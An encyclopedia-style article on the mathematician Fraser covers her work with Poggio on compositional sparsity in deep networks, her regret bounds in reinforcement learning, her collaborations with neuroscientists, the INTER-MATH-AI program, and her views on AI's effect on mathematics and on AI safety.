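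Shallow networks suffer from the curse of dimensionality. To approximate functions of d inputs with smoothness s (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives) to within an error ε, a shallow network needs on the order of ε^(−d/s) parameters. This estimate comes from approximation by polynomials. Polynomials of degree below k come within about k^(−s) of the target, so k has to be about ε^(−1/s), and a shallow network needs about k^d units to reproduce all of these polynomials. For d = 8, s = 1 and ε = 0.1, k is 10 and the network needs about 100 million parameters. For 1,000 inputs, with the same s and ε, it needs about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. No reasonable method of approximation does better if it has to work for every function of this smoothness.

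Many functions have more structure than that. In his course slides *Sparse Compositionality* (2025), Poggio uses a function of eight inputs built as a tree. Four small functions each combine two of the inputs, two more combine the four results in pairs, and a last one combines those two results. A deep network with the same layout only has to approximate seven functions of two inputs. Each takes about ε^(−2) = 100 parameters, for a total of about 700. A similar tree with 1,000 inputs has 999 nodes and needs about 100,000 parameters. In the general theorem, which Poggio proved with Hrushikesh Mhaskar in 2016, the parameter count comes from summing ε^(−d_v/s_v) over all nodes v, where d_v is the number of inputs to the node and s_v is its smoothness.

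These figures ignore constants, which can matter because errors in the lower nodes pass upwards. If each node can double the error in its inputs, an error of e at every node can grow to 7e at the top of the eight-input tree. Keeping the total below 0.1 then requires an error of 1/70 at each node, which takes 4,900 parameters per node and 34,300 altogether. That is about fifty times the original estimate but still far below 100 million.

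The figure for shallow networks applies to functions of eight inputs in general, and the 2024 article does not prove that a shallow network needs that many parameters for a function that is a tree. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, cites results that partly close this gap. For instance, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved in 2016 that for some functions a network with one nonlinear layer needs exponentially many units, while a network with two needs only polynomially many.

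Small parts also help with generalization. Theorists often bound the gap between the error on training data and on new data using the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. According to a theorem that Poggio and Fraser quote, if each unit in a layer uses only k of n possible inputs, the layer's contribution to the complexity is multiplied by √(k/n). If each unit sees a 3-by-3 patch of a 30-by-30 image, this factor is √(9/900), or one tenth. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, have such layers.

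### Does every efficiently computable function have this structure?

Poggio and Fraser call a function of d variables compositionally sparse if it can be built from simpler functions that each use at most a fixed number of inputs, and if the number of these simpler functions grows no faster than a polynomial in d. They state that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has this property. For functions of real numbers, they also require Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast the output can change.

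For functions of bits, the claim is correct and follows from standard complexity theory. A Turing machine, the usual mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape. One can write its computation as a table with a row for each step and a column for each tape cell. Each entry depends on at most three neighbouring entries in the row above, because the machine acts on one cell at a time. A computation of 1,000 steps therefore gives a table of about a million entries. If the number of steps is polynomial in the input length, so is the size of the table.

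The claim excludes something, since most functions are not compositionally sparse. There are 2^(2^d) yes/no functions of d bits, and for large d, polynomial-size circuits can compute only a tiny fraction of them.

The 2024 article states the claim as a theorem but leaves the proof to an earlier memo, *How Deep Sparse Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio, 2023). In *Position*, a 2025 paper from Poggio's group, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues call the claim a conjecture of the 2024 article and prove it. They convert the Turing machine, which runs for T steps, into a circuit with about T log T gates, then split any gate with more than two inputs into a tree of two-input gates. For example, a 12-input AND gate becomes 11 gates in four layers.

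Poggio and Xu had already conceded in *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (February 2025) that "some of our statements may have been imprecise and thus potentially misleading". They maintained that the general claims were correct and set out to supply definitions and proofs. The reworked October version, whose title page names Poggio and the language model GPT-5, handles real numbers more carefully. It rounds the inputs and outputs to a fixed number of binary digits, builds a circuit for the rounded function, and replaces each gate with a small piece of neural network. If the output changes at most L times as fast as the input, rounding to n digits adds an error of at most L·2^(−n).

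This construction fills a gap in the 2024 argument. The theorem about deep networks requires smooth parts, but the gates of a circuit are not smooth, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a function that is merely computable. In the new version, the network reads the binary digits of the input instead of the numbers themselves.

The 2024 article also claims the converse, that a computable function with small parts is efficiently computable. This is false unless an efficient procedure can generate the circuits, a condition called uniformity. One counterexample uses a sequence of yes/no questions that a computer can answer, but only very slowly. For each d, the function of d inputs always returns the answer to question d. It is constant, and therefore compositionally sparse, but finding that constant may take more than polynomial time. The October version discusses uniformity briefly and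 proves only the original direction.

### How training finds the parts

A network with the right layout may exist without any practical way to find it. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali that no efficient algorithm can learn every circuit of polynomial size from examples of inputs and outputs, provided there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, a computer can quickly run an encryption routine with a secret key, so the routine is compositionally sparse, but the encryption would be worthless if a learner could predict its output from examples. Compositional sparsity therefore can't fully explain why deep learning works, since functions that can't be learned efficiently also have it.

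Some compositionally sparse functions are much easier to learn. In a staircase function such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, each term multiplies the previous one by a new variable. A learner can find x₁ first and then use it to find the later terms. Researchers have proved that a form of gradient descent, the usual training method, learns such functions in polynomial time on specially designed networks.

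Training data that include intermediate results also help. If the examples for the eight-input tree gave the output of all seven nodes, the learner would face seven separate problems with two inputs each. Poggio and Fraser argue that simple transformers, the type of network used in chatbots, could learn any efficiently computable function from data that record every step of the computation. Eran Malach had independently proved a similar result in 2023 for models that predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

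Ordinary text contains only some of the intermediate steps. Poggio and Fraser conjecture that transformers still discover a sparse structure, because their attention mechanism selects a few relevant words at each stage. For example, a trained model would rely mainly on "apple", "fell" and "from" to complete "The red apple fell from the". They leave open how well transformers can recover an unknown structure when the intermediate results are missing. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 2025 study of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first represented Texas internally and then produced Austin. This is evidence that a trained model can use intermediate steps, but it doesn't explain how training produced them.

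Even a simple function can have many suitable structures. For example, 135,135 different trees of two-input products can multiply eight numbers, and nobody knows in general which structure a network will learn, or why. Danhofer and colleagues also consider a rival explanation for the success of deep learning, the manifold learning assumption that the data lie near a low-dimensional surface. They object that real data often depart from the idealized surfaces in theoretical work, and that the map from the data to the surface may itself be hard to learn. They think the two explanations may be complementary.

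Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, adds that in practice gradient descent often seems to need dense networks with far more parameters than the final function requires. This weakens one argument of the 2024 article, that a small network with the right layout makes the search efficient. Poggio also predicts that, if the theory is right, it should be possible to delete most of the weights in certain layers of a trained transformer with little loss of accuracy. He cites reports of models that still work well in some cases after losing up to 99% of their weights. These results show that a sparse network can perform well after training, but not whether its connections match the structure of the task.

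## The Ottawa post, collaborators and public work on AI

In October 2026 the University of Ottawa listed Fraser as an associate professor in its Department of Mathematics and Statistics. Neither she nor the university gives a starting year online, but she took up the post after her time in Toronto, and so after her 2013 doctorate.

Fraser's courses at the University of Ottawa include manifold theory, topology, group theory and machine learning, and she has taught several of them in French. In early 2025 she taught a course for the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto. University of Ottawa students attended in person and the others joined by video. According to the Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* description, the course was open to 50 graduate students in mathematics, who needed no experience of machine learning or coding. It started with ordinary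 least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data, and focused on learning theory, including the VC dimension. Students could choose how much of their coursework was theory and how much was programming.

### Brains, selves and electric fish

Fraser is especially interested in the connection between machine learning and neuroscience. She looks for principles that govern learning in both brains and machines, and takes ideas for algorithms from biological learning.

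Much of this work has been with Georg Northoff, who is at the University of Ottawa and The Royal, a mental health hospital in the city. In 2021 they and three colleagues published a study of intrinsic neural timescales in *Communications Biology*. A brain region's timescale is roughly how long its activity continues to resemble its earlier activity. Regions that follow rapid changes in light or sound tend to have short timescales, and regions that combine information over several seconds tend to have longer ones. The study found that the hierarchy of timescales matches the brain's spatial hierarchy of core and periphery.

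Northoff and Fraser also assembled a team of Canadian and British researchers for a project that ran from 2020 to 2023 and won one of ten grants from the Canada–UK AI Initiative. The project's title describes the self as an "agent-environment nexus", which places the self in the link between an agent and its surroundings rather than in the agent alone. The team planned to develop clinical tools alongside machine learning theory. The university credits the project with new AI methods for customizing psychiatric care, but its short account doesn't describe the methods or mention any clinic that uses them.

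"Augmenting human selves through artificial agents – lessons from the brain" (2022) has the same theme. As the title indicates, the article is about machines that are modelled on the brain and add to what a person can do. Northoff and Fraser contributed equally to it, and their five co-authors included Karl Friston, a British neuroscientist known for a general theory of how brains reduce surprise.

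Fraser's work with the neuroscientist Leonard Maler is much more concrete. Gymnotiform fish, which live in the rivers of Central and South America, produce a weak electric field and sense how nearby objects distort it, so they can look for food in complete darkness. In a 2022 article in the *Journal of Experimental Biology*, C. Mirmiran, Fraser and Maler studied how the paths of such a fish change as it learns its way around. The paths are evidence of what the fish remembers, because a fish that knows where the food is can swim there more directly than one that has to search.

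Her applied work also includes papers on automatically assessing damaged concrete, which she and several co-authors presented in 2020 and 2022. The damage comes from a reaction between alkalis in the cement and minerals in the stones, which produces a gel that swells and cracks the concrete from inside.

### How much an inexperienced agent must lose

Agent and environment are also the basic terms of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. The standard model, the Markov decision process (MDP), consists of states, actions, and rules that give the reward and the probabilities of the next state for each action in each state. A policy chooses an action in every state. An agent's regret is the reward it would have collected with the best policy minus the reward it collected.

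Fraser's first papers on the subject, from 2017 to 2019, were written with Nicholas Denis and dealt with options. An option is a ready-made routine, such as "walk to the door", that an agent can choose as if it were a single action. Suppose a robot has four possible moves and its goal is 60 moves away. There are 4⁶⁰, or about 10³⁶, sequences of that length. If the robot has four routines of ten moves each, and some sequence of them leads to the goal, it makes only six choices, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences to consider.

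In a 2018 workshop paper, Denis and Fraser derived bounds on regret "by analogy with semi-supervised learning", the two-step learning that Fraser had analysed in 2016. The analogy is natural because an agent can explore a building's layout before it receives any reward, much as a learner can study inputs without labels.

In *Inexperienced RL Agents Can't Get It Right*, Fraser and Létourneau (2022) turned to the regret that no agent can avoid. Both gave their address as Ottawa's Department of Computer Science, which is not Fraser's own department. Their agent faces a succession of tasks from a family of MDPs that share states and actions. They defined a version of the fat-shattering dimension for such families, again extending a measure of how arbitrary labels can be. Their theorem gives a constant lower bound c on the regret of any agent that has taken too few steps, where c depends on the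 family's ability to shatter some number d of states.

A simple maze shows how a bound of this kind arises. The agent passes eight junctions in a fixed order and picks the left or right door at each. One door gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and both lead to the next junction. The family contains a maze for each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of rewarded doors, so it shatters the eight junctions.

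On the first walk, the doors the agent has already tried don't help it choose the next one, because every continuation of the pattern is still possible. Averaged over the 256 mazes, any strategy earns 4, while the best policy earns 8. The average regret is therefore 4, so the agent's expected regret is 4 or more in at least one maze. After that walk, the agent knows the whole pattern and need not lose anything on a second walk through the same maze, so the bound applies only to an agent that hasn't walked the maze before.

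"Fat" refers to a margin. If the better door gave a reward of 0.51 and the other 0.49, a wrong choice would lose only 0.02. The average regret over the first walk would then be 0.08 instead of 4, even though the family would still contain every pattern. The bound therefore depends on both the number of shattered states and how clearly good actions differ from bad ones.

Fraser and Létourneau wanted to know how the structure of a family affects the efficiency of learning, which the maze can also illustrate. Suppose the family contains only four mazes, those in which the rewarded side always stays the same or always alternates. An agent that knows this can work out which maze it is in after two junctions, and its average regret falls to 1. It could learn this regularity from earlier mazes. The full family has no regularity to learn, so if each new maze is chosen at random, the agent's average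 regret is 4 every time.

No improvement in the algorithm can remove such a bound, so it is a stronger result than a finding that existing agents do badly. It describes the worst case, and an agent may do better if it is lucky or faces an easier task. Fraser and Létourneau state the bound for tasks that change in separate steps, but they consider the insight informative for environments that change continually.

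Two later papers are about agents that can't see everything. In one, which appeared as a preprint in 2021 and a conference paper in 2024, C. Beeler, Fraser and colleagues studied navigation under uncertainty, originally in a nautical setting. A navigator who doesn't know a ship's position can assign a probability to each possible position and revise these probabilities after every observation. If the ship is equally likely to be in either of two bays, and a lighthouse is visible 80% of the time from the first and 20% from the second, then seeing the lighthouse raises the probability of the first bay from 50% to 80%.

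In the other paper, from 2023, Létourneau, Fraser and two colleagues study active measuring, in which the agent decides when to look. If looking takes effort, an agent that looks constantly wastes some of it, and one that seldom looks acts on old information. An agent that makes ten moves without looking is in effect following a fixed routine, so the problem resembles the earlier one about options.

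### INTER-MATH-AI

Fraser started INTER-MATH-AI (IMA) because she had noticed that standard machine learning software often served science and technology companies poorly. Their highly technical processes call for applied mathematics as well. A large company can hire someone trained in one subject and teach them the other. Small and medium-sized companies usually can't afford to, so Fraser designed the program to train people in both subjects for them.

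The Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada funds IMA through CREATE, a scheme that pays for the training of graduate students and postdoctoral fellows. The University of Ottawa's *Over $3.25 million in NSERC grants for two unique projects*, published on 9 June 2022, puts IMA's share at $1.65 million over six years. Fraser's team came from the University of Ottawa, McGill University, the Université de Montréal and the University of Guelph. Two AI institutes, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto, support the program as partners, as do two mathematics institutes, the Centre de recherches mathématiques in Montreal and the Fields Institute.

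The first students arrived in the fall of 2022. They were mathematics students interested in AI and AI students interested in mathematics, and the plan was for them to work together on applied problems. They would also do internships at small and medium-sized technology companies, in a field other than their own. The university expected to find future employers through its campus in Kanata North, Ottawa's technology park.

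Ethics is central to the design. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, took charge of that part and of helping to ensure that applicants came from varied backgrounds. According to the University of Guelph's *$3.3 Million in NSERC Funding Awarded to Two Projects* (2022), Graham Taylor, a machine learning researcher there, would run a workshop and talks on building AI systems compatible with human values. Mihai Nica, a Guelph mathematician, was another expert on the proposal. Fraser said she mainly wanted students to acquire "the courage to cross disciplinary boundaries and to keep ethics in mind".

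These announcements date from the program's first months, so they show its aims but not how its graduates have fared. The latest activity on Fraser's website is a call for applications for fall 2025. Six years of funding starting in 2022 would last until about 2028.

### Will machines change mathematics?

Fraser has also taken part in a debate about how AI will affect mathematics. The debate became prominent at the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium, which she organized with Kevin Buzzard, Michael Harris and Alma Steingart. The Fields Institute holds these symposia to explore the work of a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The 2022 honouree, Akshay Venkatesh, said "we have enough math talks" and asked for a discussion of technology's effect on mathematics instead (Skuse, 2025, *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

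One of the speakers, Geordie Williamson, described three research projects that had used machine learning. *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium*, on the blog siliconreckoner, compares them to the computer experiments that mathematicians had been doing for decades. One of the three was about knots. Researchers trained a neural network on nearly two million known knots and a million random ones, until it could predict a knot's signature, a whole number that helps tell knots apart, from other invariants. They then identified three invariants that seemed to matter most: the slope, the volume and the injectivity radius, all of which describe the geometry of the space around the knot. This led them to a conjecture, which they later proved:

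|2σ − slope| ≤ c · volume / (injectivity radius)³

Here σ is the signature and c is a constant. The signature is therefore close to half the slope unless the volume is large or the injectivity radius is small. The network helped identify the right quantities, but people formulated and proved the statement.

The symposium led the American Mathematical Society to commission a double special issue of its *Bulletin* on the question "Will machines change mathematics?", with Fraser as a guest editor. Chambert-Loir (2024), in *Bulletin of the AMS issue*, listed some of the first articles for other users of Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The contributors included Buzzard, Jeremy Avigad, Andrew Granville and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Davis argued that mathematicians rely on common sense more than people notice,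 which could make their articles hard for an AI system to understand. Fraser's article with Poggio appeared in the *Bulletin* the same year.

In August 2024 the Fields Institute marked a hundred years since the International Congress of Mathematicians met in Toronto. Fraser chaired a session on new paradigms at the event. She and Colin McLarty also moderated a panel with Mikhail Belkin, Heather Macbeth and Ravi Vakil, mainly about formal proof and AI in research. That December, *Science* interviewed her for an article about a mathematics test that was still too hard for AI.

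Fraser gave her own view most fully to Skuse, whose article appeared on the Heidelberg Laureate Forum blog in February 2025. She thought it "quite likely" that machines would be able to do most of what pure mathematicians do when they prove theorems. She called this "an existential threat to mathematicians" because people were "asleep at the wheel", assuming either that AI would not bring big changes or that everything would somehow turn out fine. She meant a threat to mathematicians and their way of working, not to human survival.

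Buzzard was more doubtful in the same article. He gave the idea that AI would be "proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026" as an example of where hype could lead. Forward (2026) reports in *'We're all reeling'* that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, on 20 November 2026. Schmitt (2026) reports in *Can AI do maths without mathematicians?* that some 10,000 OpenAI agents had partly solved the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid motion in September. Fraser's forecast has held up much better than Buzzard's doubts.

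But she had also told Skuse that mathematics is "an inter-human activity", and that people may not want a machine to prove a theorem even if it can. She compared this to athletics, which people still value although cars are faster than runners.

The experience of Toronto mathematician Ilia Binder shows why the question matters. Binder had worked for 35 years on Brennan's conjecture, a problem from 1978, when an OpenAI model solved it in three hours. Seale (2026), in *How AI is really changing math*, quotes him as saying that he understood all the steps but "had no idea what it was doing". Binder and three colleagues then made the proof useful to other mathematicians by shortening it and strengthening its central argument. Binder also found in it an idea that was new to his field.

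### A book on AI safety

Fraser's concerns in the 2025 interview went beyond mathematics. She said that AI tools can strengthen what people value or badly damage it, and that the time to consider action was before they became "quite dangerous, and hard to regulate appropriately". She also worried about equal access to the tools. She did not propose specific rules or estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe in the published remarks.

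She has since described on her website a new line of work that uses ideas from the mathematics of learning systems to help people outside the field make sense of the rapid development of AI. In particular, she wants to help them consider AI safety "from the point of view of societies and other living systems". She is writing a book on the subject but gives no title, publisher or date on the site.

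"RL in context – towards a framing that enables cybernetics-style questions", a workshop paper that she and Létourneau presented in 2024, may be related. Cybernetics, a field that flourished in the mid-twentieth century, studied feedback and control in machines, animals and societies. One of its typical questions is how a system keeps itself stable while its surroundings change. That question doesn't arise in the usual model of reinforcement learning, where the reward is given and the agent's only problem is how to collect more of it. A society and the AI systems it adopts are part of each other's environment, so an account of safety from the society's side would have to deal with feedback in both directions.
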